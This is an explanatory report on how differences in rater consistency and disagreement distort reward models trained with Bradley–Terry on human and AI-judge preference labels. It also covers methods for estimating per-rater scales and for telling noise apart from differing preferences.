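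Comparing every pair equally often doesn't guarantee the right order either. In Xing's example of a wrong ranking, the true utilities are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. In one version, λ is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 88%. Every majority is correct, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%. The fitted scores rank B first at about 1.11, then A at about 0.98 and C at 0.

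The same error distorts how the model weighs qualities that different pools judge. Suppose a point of safety is worth as much as a point of style. Noisy raters label pairs that differ only in safety, and careful raters label pairs that differ only in style. The model learns a weight of 0.5 for safety and 2 for style, so it treats one point of style as worth four points of safety.

Of two new responses, one is a full point safer but half a point worse in style, so its true advantage is 0.5. The model calculates that advantage as 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 and scores the less safe response higher. The bus survey in which tired passengers answered all the fare questions had the same error, but here the noise differs between people. Safety labels could be noisier because a harmful detail in a fluent answer is easy to miss. If style labels were noisier, the model would overvalue safety instead.

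Training a language model on these rewards can make the error worse. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability from one response to another if developers let the model move far from its original behaviour.

An auditor should check for this problem by tabulating which pool labelled which kind of pair. If one pool labelled all the safety comparisons and another labelled all the style comparisons, the learned trade-off between safety and style depends on the untested assumption that the two pools have equal λs. The auditor can then ask both pools to label a small set of pairs that connect the two groups of comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, the model predicts that C will beat A with 62% of the votes, but an even mix of raters would give A 65%. About 50 labels comparing A with C would usually be enough to expose the error.

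Where comparisons form loops, the auditor can also use a test that Xing describes. The log-odds around a loop should add up to zero, apart from sampling error. In Xing's example, they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. The test cannot detect the problem in the first example because nobody compares A with C, so there is no loop.

### Firm disagreement that looks like weak preference

Raters in a pool can also have different preferences. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer response X and 30% always prefer response Y. No rater is unsure, but the fitted reward gap is only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, the same as if every rater picked X 70% of the time.

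The missing information is usually called hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines it as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that a standard fit to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which can differ from the ranking by average utility.

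They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's labels learns to leave the grant out, although it matters greatly to the students who need it.

Choice noise can let the strength of a minority's preference affect the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 20% of users who are low-income students gain 5 from hearing about the grant and the other 80% lose 0.1, for an average gain of 0.92. If everyone chooses with perfect consistency, only 20% of the labels favour mentioning the grant, and its fitted score is 1.39 lower than the alternative's. If everyone has λ = 1, the low-income students still almost always choose the grant, but the nearly indifferent majority splits almost evenly, so the grant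 wins 58% of the labels.

Halpern and colleagues report a general result of this kind for raters who share one λ and have utilities between 0 and 1. When λ is large, the best response has, in the worst case, an average utility at least about λ times that of the response Bradley–Terry ranks first. More consistent raters can therefore make the loss worse.

When pools differ in both preferences and λ, the more consistent pool has more influence. Suppose noisy raters supply 60% of the labels and prefer X by a gap of 1, while careful raters supply 40% and prefer Y by a gap of 1. X gets 62% of the noisy raters' votes but 12% of the careful raters' votes. Overall it gets 42%, so the model learns a higher reward for Y, although most raters prefer X and the preferences are equally strong. A higher λ can come from careful reading, which some developers may want to give more influence, but it can also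 come from a better interface or from reading in one's first language, which are poor reasons to give a group more influence.

Recent work on disagreement mostly leaves out such differences in λ. Dong and colleagues give all annotators the same amount of noise, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes a common temperature. Both papers' results show what disagreement does even when all annotators are equally consistent.

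Dong and colleagues describe three responses in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with two-thirds of the pooled votes. This can happen even if every rater has a consistent ranking. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08 rather than zero, so no set of scores can fit them. A failed loop test can therefore come from disagreement among raters as well as from differences in λ.

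More labels of the same kind can't recover the average utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a model can't learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater is too little to tell indifference from an even split of strong opinions. Average utility isn't always the better target, though, because it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

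An auditor needs to know who gave each label to tell disagreement from noise. Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one in each of ten pairs, and long answers win 70% of the votes. If the raters are identical but noisy, each will pick about three short answers. If they firmly disagree, about 30% of them will pick the short answer nearly every time. Noise alone can't explain a rater who reliably votes against the majority, since no positive λ predicts that.

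### Why standardising each dataset is not a cure

A common way to make rewards comparable is to divide them by their standard deviation. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the usual formula, which subtracts the batch mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *ReCal* (2026), on training a system to route questions to different language models, standardises the training signal within each dataset so that no dataset dominates. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each of several rewards before combining them.

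These methods aim to make training stable, and they can do that. They don't make preferences comparable. If a developer fits each dataset separately, the fitted rewards are λu, and their standard deviation is λ times the true spread of utility. Dividing one by the other gives:

λu / (λ × SD(u)) = u / SD(u)

λ cancels, which makes the method look like a solution. But the result is in units of the dataset's true spread, and that can differ between datasets. For example:

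| | λ | True spread | Standard deviation of fitted rewards | Size of a true gap of 1 after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dataset 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Both sets of fitted rewards already have a standard deviation of 1, so standardising them changes nothing. The two datasets would appear to a developer to be on the same scale, although the same true gap counts four times as much in the second as in the first.

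Standardising can also create a problem. If λ were 1 in both datasets, a true gap of 1 would be the same size in each before standardising, but afterwards it would again be 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. A dataset would gain influence only because its responses were nearly identical.

In the example where the model ranked C above A, standardising each pool's scores makes A and C tie. The noisy pool's scores are 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so A ends up 2 above B. The careful pool's scores are 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so C also ends up 2 above B. With only two responses in each dataset, the standardised gap is always 2, whatever the true gap.

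*Part I* (2025) found a practical form of this problem in training language models to reason. On easy material, nearly all the rewards were alike, so dividing by their very small standard deviation greatly exaggerated the remaining differences. Training was more stable without the division. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found that another shortcut, dividing the rewards for each type of user by their average, produced highly biased estimates in a simulated maze.

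Standardising does remove differences in λ if the true spread is the same in every dataset, for instance because each pool rated a random sample of the same responses and wanted the same things. But the developer has to fit a separate model to each dataset first. If one model is trained on the pooled labels, dividing its scores by a constant can't undo the compression of large gaps. A more general remedy is to estimate λ for each source together with the rewards, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does for individual crowdworkers.

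### Evidence from real preference datasets

A direct test of these distortions would measure λ in two real pools, fit reward models to the pools separately and together, and compare the learned reward gaps. The published evidence falls short of this, and most of it concerns related problems.

The clearest evidence of compression comes from adding artificial noise to labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the labels in four public datasets. Swapping 30% has the same effect on the vote shares as replacing 60% of the labels with coin tosses, which amounts to adding a large pool with λ = 0. It limits every majority to 70% and every fitted gap to 0.85. As expected, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50% as the noise increased.

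Accuracy fell less noticeably. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Because guessing is right half the time, a model that fell from 70% to 55% would have kept 79% of its accuracy but lost most of its ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

Shen and colleagues also found that predictions for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless chatbots, moved faster towards 50% than those for some other datasets. They suggest that its labels were noisier to begin with. But they found that HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar responses than one of the other datasets, so smaller true gaps could be the reason instead.

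Accuracy can miss differences between raters entirely. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, used ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 by 1,394 people, some of whom used a much wider range of the scale than others. Giving each person their own slope and offset reduced the Bradley–Terry loss on new comparisons by 5.7%, but accuracy stayed at exactly 68.3%, as expected when scores are only rescaled. Most of the gain came from a minority of unusual raters. The slopes describe how people use a rating scale, which may differ from how consistently they choose.

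Weak evidence suggests that pooling can also change rankings. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), experts compared five possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. A model with a slope and an offset for each expert always ranked the question author's intended answer in the top three, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked it last at least once. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the slopes.

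Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cyclic variation, which no set of scores can represent, made up about 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The misfit was small, and differences in λ are only one possible cause because the votes combine many people and prompts.

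Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what happens when raters use different criteria. In half of HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Jailbreaks where the model prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
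|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise nobody had explicitly chosen. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because the raters for the two halves answered different questions. But its data has the layout that makes split labelling risky. If raters judged helpfulness more consistently than harm, a combined model would give helpfulness extra weight for that reason alone.

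Firm disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels for each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. In samples of these pairs, the researchers found that differences over the right length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement seems to reflect taste rather than carelessness, although the researchers judged the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately.

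According to the derivation, pairs on which raters disagree should get smaller fitted gaps than pairs on which they all agree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave both kinds similar gaps. This is partly because developers often keep only the majority's choice, which turns a 70/30 split into a unanimous label before training. But the result was similar when the researchers trained on every label.

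The derivation assumes a model that can fit each pair freely, but a real reward model has to predict votes on new responses from their text. If most raters like detailed answers, the model may score a detailed answer highly without recognising which prompts will divide people. Training on every label reduced the models' confidence overall. In one dataset, the average probability they gave their preferred response fell from 79% to 67% even on pairs where annotators agreed. Disagreement on some pairs may therefore shrink the gaps on others, so an auditor needs the individual labels to identify the divided pairs.

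## Estimating a separate consistency for each rater

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can correct many of these distortions by estimating a separate λ for each rater. The model is the Bradley–Terry model with a subscript added:

P(rater r prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−λᵣ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

All raters share the utilities u, and only λᵣ differs between them. Sharing the utilities makes the λs comparable, but it is also the model's riskiest assumption.

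### What shared comparisons identify

Suppose one rater prefers A to B 88% of the time and another prefers A 62% of the time. Their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. Both raters face the same gap, so it cancels:

λ₁Δu / λ₂Δu = 2 / 0.5 = 4

The first rater's scale λ is 4 times the second's. The scales could be 2 and 0.5 with a gap of 1, or 4 and 1 with a gap of 0.5, so the analyst still has to fix one number. Analysts usually set one rater's λ to 1 or make the average of ln λ across raters zero.

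This is enough to fix the earlier example, in which noisy raters compared A with B, careful raters compared C with B, and the model wrongly ranked C above A. If the careful raters also compare A with B, they will choose A 88% of the time. In their units, A is 2 above B and C is only 1 above B, so A correctly ranks above C.

The raters' relative scale can be estimated only if the shared gap is not zero, because if both raters split evenly between A and B, their answers are compatible with any pair of scales. A small gap gives an imprecise estimate. Even with shares of 88% and 62%, 100 answers from each rater give a 95% interval for the relative scale of roughly 1.7 to 10, so an analyst needs many shared comparisons to measure λ well.

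The raters don't have to label the same pairs. Suppose the first rater prefers A to B and B to C, each 73% of the time. With that rater's λ fixed at 1, both gaps are 1, so A is 2 above C. If the second rater compares only A with C and also prefers A 73% of the time, the second rater's λ is 0.5. Raters with no items in common can also be linked through a third rater who overlaps with both.

But a connected set of comparisons is not always enough to estimate separate scales. In the original version of the example, comparisons link A to B and B to C, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can score all three. A model with separate scales has three unknowns (two gaps and a relative scale) but only two vote shares to estimate them from. The developer needs at least one comparison that two raters' answers both help to predict.

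### Fitting the model

The simplest way to fit the model is to alternate between utilities and scales:

1. Set every λᵣ to 1 and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to get starting utilities.
2. Hold the utilities fixed. For each rater, fit a logistic regression of their choices on the utility gaps, without a constant. The slope is that rater's λᵣ.
3. Hold the scales fixed, multiply each gap by the rater's λᵣ in the model, and refit the utilities.
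4. Rescale so that the average of ln λᵣ is zero. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are each easy to solve, but the joint problem can have several local solutions, so trying different starting points is worthwhile.

Raters with few labels need special treatment. Someone who has given three answers, all of which agree with the fitted utilities, would get an infinite λ. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average rater. If the average of ln λ is zero, the shrunken estimate is ω ln λᵣ, with:

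ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance of ln λ between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose τ² is 0.25 and two raters each have a raw estimate of 4. The first has few labels and a V of 1, while the second has many labels and a V of 0.01. The first rater's estimate shrinks to 1.3, but the second's shrinks only to 3.8. Adding a penalty on (ln λᵣ)² to step 2 has a similar effect and also works when the raw estimate is infinite. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses alternating updates with penalties that pull each AI judge's scale towards 1.

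The fit weights a rater's answers differently depending on the utility gap, rather than multiplying them all by one weight. In step 3, an answer moves the utility gap in proportion to λᵣ(y − p), where y is 1 if the rater chose i and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave to i. The information an answer carries about the gap is λᵣ²p(1 − p). When two options are nearly equal, one answer from a rater with λ = 2 therefore carries as much information as 16 answers from a rater with λ = 0.5. At a gap of 4, an answer from the λ = 0.5 rater carries about 20 times as much information as one from the λ = 2 rater, because the λ = 2 rater almost always gives the same answer.

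The alternation also creates a feedback loop. Raters whose answers agree with the fitted utilities get a higher λ, which usually gives them more influence over the utilities in the next round.

### Earlier models of crowdworkers

Educational testing has long used a similar parameter, called discrimination, to measure how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. In 2016, Otani and colleagues gave each crowdworker a discrimination parameter in a model of machine translation quality. The workers compared each system with a fixed reference.

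The best-known crowdsourced version of Bradley–Terry works differently. In Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013, each worker has a probability η of reporting the preference that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model generates, and otherwise reports the opposite:

P(worker prefers i to j) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

In Crowd-BT, a worker with η = 0.9 gives the wrong answer at least 10% of the time, however large the gap between the items, so the model suits workers who sometimes click at random or misread the instructions. A separate λ suits workers who have trouble seeing small differences, because a worker with a low λ makes many mistakes on close pairs but hardly any on very unequal ones.

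Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested both models on eight small language models that compared summaries of news articles. They measured how well each method's ranking of the summaries matched human scores:

| Method | Using only which summary each judge picked | Using each judge's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.473 | 0.494 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 | Not applicable |
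| Separate λ for each judge | 0.483 | 0.505 |

The figures are average rank correlations. With the same input, Crowd-BT and fitting a separate λ for each judge did equally well, and both were only slightly better than treating all the judges alike. Using probabilities instead of picks made a bigger difference.

### Scales for AI judges

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to rank language models. Other language models act as judges, each comparing two models' answers to a prompt. The framework estimates one utility for each ranked model and one λ for each judge.

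Their identifiability theorem assumes that at least two of the ranked models differ in utility. If two sets of parameters, (u, λ) and (ũ, λ̃), give the same probability for every pair and every judge, then there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that:

ũ = au + b and λ̃ = λ/a

The data therefore determine everything except the zero point and unit of the utilities. Xu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring that λ be positive and that the utilities and the logarithms of the scales each sum to zero. They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of comparisons grows, provided every judge has some chance of seeing every pair.

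They estimated scales for 20 judges on two collections of prompts, MT-Bench and UltraFeedback. These are some of the results:

| Judge | λ on MT-Bench | λ on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Moonshot-v1-32k | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Marin-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.09 | 0.80 |

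On MT-Bench, 14 of the 20 judges had a λ between 1.1 and 2.0, and a few of the others were close to random. Model size predicted λ poorly, and the small Qwen2.5-7B had a much higher λ than several larger models. The best judges had largely stable λs between MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, but Llama-4-Scout's was nine times as high on UltraFeedback as on MT-Bench, and Mixtral's was less than a sixth as high. Xu and colleagues' description of the scales as largely stable between the two datasets therefore does not fit every judge.

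Only the ratios between judges' λ values are meaningful. Kimi-K2-Thinking had a λ of 1.82 on MT-Bench, 2.22 on UltraFeedback and 3.51 in a third test with a different panel. The logarithms of a panel's λ values must add up to zero, so a single near-random judge raises everyone else's λ. A developer therefore can't take a judge's λ from one panel and use it in another.

A low λ also has several possible causes. Each ranked model has a single utility for all prompts, so a judge who correctly prefers a weaker model's answer to a particular prompt appears to have made a mistake. Xu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, which lowers the λ of judges who often declare ties. And if the order of the answers is random, a judge who always picks the first one will have a λ near zero despite following a perfectly predictable rule. To account for this position bias, Ba and colleagues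 estimate it for each judge, while Qian and colleagues average each judge's judgments over both orders.

Separate scales changed the rankings only modestly:

- On MT-Bench, the order of the five models was the same with and without them.
- In the researchers' own dataset, with 45 models and 18 judges, 24 models kept the same rank and none moved more than four places.
- On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 rose from third to first among 20 models, and the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

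The Chatbot Arena result is the best evidence that the method helps, because the method was not fitted to the human votes. But GPT-4 scored only 0.728 against Claude-v1's 0.725, and their 95% intervals overlapped almost completely.

Another test used six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Fitting a separate scale for each judge raised the rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference scores came from applying the same method to all the data, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary fit.

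Xu and colleagues also report that separate scales make the estimates more precise. In their own dataset, the average 95% interval narrowed from 0.211 to 0.185. But this apparent gain comes from a change of unit, because the distance between the best and worst models also shrank, from 2.21 to 1.84. Relative to that distance, the intervals were slightly wider with separate scales.

In simulations, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true score less often as the data grew, while those from the model with separate scales still contained it close to 95% of the time. The ordinary model's failure may again be partly due to a difference in units. Every judge in these simulations was equally likely to see every pair, so with enough data the ordinary model would still have ranked the items correctly.

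To see how many pairs the method needs, Xu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed but limited them to fewer pairs. With just enough pairs to connect the 45 models (4.4% of all pairs), the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.61. With twice as many pairs, it was 0.82. They did not test reduced overlap between judges, and they leave the theory for limited overlap to future work.

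### Making λ depend on the rater's background

Human raters often give too few answers for a reliable λ of their own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, from December 2025, instead predicts λ from what the developer knows about the rater, such as age, education and experience with language models. The reward and the scale are both weighted sums:

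Reward of a response = θ·φ

Scale of a rater = ψ₀ + γ·ψ

The vector φ contains features of the prompt and response, taken from a language model, while ψ₀ and ψ describe the rater. The weight on ψ₀ is fixed at 1 to set the unit. The algorithm alternates between the two sets of weights, taking a small step that improves θ with γ held fixed, then a small step that improves γ using the new θ. The paper proves that if the algorithm starts close enough to the true weights, it approaches them up to a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

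The method also gives confidence intervals. For n comparisons, the 95% interval for a response's reward is:

θ·φ ± 1.96 √(φᵀSφ/n)

The matrix S measures the uncertainty in θ, including the uncertainty from not knowing the raters' scales. In simulations, intervals computed from S contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time.

The intervals for the difference between two responses are less convincing. The paper adds the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. For two similar responses, the errors largely cancel in the difference, so the interval will be much too wide. In one example, two film reviews had rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18.

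The researchers applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. Compared with the baseline groups, the estimated scale was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for people fluent in English. It was 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

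The intervals around these effects, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group, are probably too narrow, because they were computed as if every comparison were independent even though each person supplied about 28 on average. The paper interprets the effects as differences in rationality, but older raters could also have a higher estimated scale because their tastes are closer to the fitted reward.

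Unlike the judge-aware framework, this model allows negative scales. The paper describes raters with a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial. When λᵣ is negative, the formula λᵣ(y − p) implies that each vote the rater gives to a response lowers that response's reward instead of raising it.

The data can't show which of two opposed groups is adversarial, because multiplying all the utilities and all the scales by −1 leaves every choice probability unchanged. This is the case a = −1 in Xu and colleagues' theorem. The sign is therefore a convention, set here by fixing the weight on ψ₀ at +1.

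### Correcting how people use a rating scale

The original PRISM scores, from 0 to 100, contain more information than comparisons do. Raj's PEBS method uses them to give each rater a slope and an offset:

Score = αᵣ × reward + βᵣ + error

The slope αᵣ is the number of points a rater adds when the model's reward rises by one unit. The offset βᵣ shows whether the rater is generous or strict, but neither parameter measures choice noise.

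Suppose one rater has a slope of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, while for another rater both values are 20. The second rater uses twice as much of the scale, but both would give the higher score to the better of two answers equally often. They have the same λ, because λ in a comparison reflects the slope divided by the size of the errors. Their offsets don't affect comparisons, because an offset shifts both answers' scores equally. PEBS corrects the slope and offset but assumes that everyone's errors are equally large.

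The method starts with one reward model trained on everyone's preferences. It then fits a straight line to each rater's scores and shrinks the slope and offset towards the average rater's, using the weight ω from above. To estimate τ² for the slopes, it takes their variance between raters and subtracts the part that sampling error would produce.

Raj tested how well the lines predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to:

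| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

On PRISM, fitting a shrunken line for each rater reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. The reduction was similar, at 9.7%, on a dataset of harmfulness ratings. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by 7.5%, and correcting the slopes as well added about one percentage point. Comparison data have no such offsets to correct, so most of the improvement has no counterpart there.

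PEBS did worse than the common line with around three ratings per person, but outperformed it with about five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to outperform the common line.

Raj also checked whether background could replace individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and English fluency, only gender was significantly related to the slopes or offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This suggests that background is a poor predictor of how an individual uses the scale. The result is compatible with the significant effects in the December 2025 paper, because a slope is different from a choice scale and a significant effect can be very small.

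### When raters value different things

All these methods compare each rater with a shared set of utilities. If some raters have different preferences, the model can only represent their disagreement as low consistency.

Suppose a large majority values three responses at A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and a small minority values them at A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0. Everyone has λ = 1, and both groups feel equally strongly. If the minority is too small to affect the shared utilities, its members will get an estimated λ of about 0.43 because they prefer B to A, even though they choose as consistently as the majority. On close pairs, the model then gives their answers less than a fifth of the weight of the majority's.

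Separate scales can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y by a gap of 1, 40% prefer Y to X by a gap of 1, and everyone has λ = 1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives X a lead of only 0.18, which reflects the division. If each rater has a separate, positive λ, the best fit sets the minority's λs to almost zero. If the majority's λ stays at 1, X leads by the full gap of 1, as if everyone had agreed. If the model allows negative scales, the minority gets λ = −1, and its votes for Y count as evidence for X.

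Qian and colleagues' formula fits every judge's scale to the same shared utilities, so a judge who consistently ranks the summaries in the opposite order will get a very low λ. The formula therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the method is less vulnerable because it rewards judges for being internally consistent rather than for agreeing with the majority.

They do have evidence that disagreement was not the main problem in their own panel. They counted how often each judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The judges with the lowest λs did this most often, and the correlation between λ and avoiding such cycles was 0.90 for summaries and 0.93 for dialogues. The panel had only eight judges, all of them small language models, so this is weak evidence about human raters.

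The concern is greater for PRISM, where Raj reports that differences in slope between raters mostly reflect differences in values, not noise in their ratings. If a rater's values differ from the average, their scores follow the shared reward less closely, which lowers their slope.

The consensus may also be wrong. Ba and colleagues describe their shared utility as a panel's consensus rather than the correct answer. In their test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, the majority of 17 AI judges was wrong 23% of the time. Judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. They would then get high λs, while a judge that avoids those mistakes would get a low one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

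Shrinkage can help or hurt minorities. Pulling λ towards 1 protects raters with few labels by restoring the influence of an average rater. But shrinkage can also erase a real difference when it pulls the slope and offset of a rater with few ratings towards the average, as PEBS does. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual raters matter to a decision.

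### Checking raters with a low λ

Before reducing anyone's influence, a developer can check whether a low λ comes from noise or from different preferences.

One check is to fit the model separately to groups of raters, for example by country, language or contractor, and use the straight-line plot and the Swait–Louviere test to compare the groups' utilities. In the example with A, B and C, a separate fit for the minority would put B first, with utilities spread as widely as the majority's.

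The order in which a group ranks the items is often the clearest evidence that its preferences differ from the majority's, since with any positive λ the model predicts that the better option gets most of the votes. If most raters prefer A but a group of low-λ raters gives B 73% of its votes against A, the group doesn't share the majority's preference, and 50 independent votes are enough to rule out chance. The developer should identify the low-λ raters with one half of the data and count their votes in the other half. Otherwise, random clickers who happened to disagree with the majority will look like a group with opposing views.

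A third check is to look for raters who agree with themselves but not with the rest. For raters with many labels, the developer can fit personal utilities to half of their answers and see whether these predict the other half better than the shared utilities do. The developer can also count cycles. If the minority raters in the example really had λ = 0.43 and the majority's utilities, about 22% of their sets of three responses would form cycles, but only 13% do, the same rate as for the majority. Detecting this difference reliably takes a few hundred sets, so raters with few labels have to be studied in groups. Repeated questions and questions with known answers measure consistency more directly.

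| What the developer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low λ, and the rater's own earlier answers predict later ones poorly | Noise, or questions the rater finds hard |
| Low λ, but the rater's own earlier answers predict later ones well | Different preferences |
| Low λ, and the rater usually picks the response on the same side | A habit related to position |
| High λ | Agreement with the other raters, who may be wrong |

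If the checks reveal a group with its own coherent preferences, the developer can give that group its own utilities and estimate a λ for each rater within it. The developer can then use the λs to compare the consistency of raters who share the same preferences. λs from different groups have no common unit, because no utility gap is known to be equal across the groups. The λs also don't determine how much each group's preferences should count, so the developer has to decide that separately.

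## Measurements that separate noise from strength of preference

When two groups of raters want different things, their λs have no common unit. To find out which group feels more strongly, a researcher has to define "more strongly" and then collect data besides ordinary choices.

### What a weaker preference could mean

Without noise, every rater would always pick the option they valued more. Their choices would reveal how they ranked the options but not how much more they valued one option than another, so "caring less" would need a separate definition.

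One definition of strength of preference is how much a person cares about one thing relative to another. A rater who would accept a rude answer to gain a little accuracy cares less about politeness, relative to accuracy, than a rater who would not. Ratios of taste weights measure this.

Another definition measures strength of preference by the risk a person would accept. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that has to choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. The order of the three outcomes doesn't settle the choice. If a person would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe, expected utility theory implies that the gap between mediocre and catastrophic is nine times the gap between good and mediocre.

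Neither definition allows absolute comparisons between people. If all of one person's utilities were ten times as large, that person would still make the same trade-offs and accept the same risks. To claim that one person minds a rude answer more than another does, an analyst needs either a second measurement in a unit that means the same for both or an assumption that links their utilities, such as that a dollar matters equally to both.

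Fang and colleagues state the problem formally for reward models that give each response a mean reward, r, and a standard deviation, s. The chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is:

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

Their first proposition is that multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves all these probabilities unchanged, because the number cancels. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 give a probability of 92%, and so do means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 1. Adding the same constant to every r also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

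### Repeating a question

The easiest extra measurement is to ask the same rater the same question again. This separates a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters. Suppose 70% of the votes favour one response. If every rater picks it with a probability of 70%, a rater will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If instead 70% of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other, every rater will repeat their answer.

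Asking a rater the same question repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of λΔu, but it doesn't separate λ from the utility gap Δu. The chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of choosing the first option and depends only on λΔu. A rater with λ = 2 and a gap of 1 will repeat their answer 79% of the time, and so will a rater with λ = 1 and a gap of 2.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using repeated pairs to monitor paid annotators. In their model, a rater treats a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Even a careful rater sometimes changes their mind, with probability δ/2. The chance that two answers to the same pair match is then:

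P(match) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This contains another product whose factors the data can't separate. If 90% of the answers match, the rater may be guessing on 20% of the pairs and never wavering on the rest, or may be considering every pair carefully and changing their mind 10% of the time. The company has to assume a value for δ, and even a careful rater will have a high δ if they are nearly indifferent.

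Liu, Wang and colleagues compare repeating questions with the usual practice of having an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Expert checks are inefficient when people disagree. In three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to check about 100 to 500 answers per rater to tell a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses, even under ideal conditions. They calculate that repeating questions usually takes fewer answers, particularly when most votes are nearly even.

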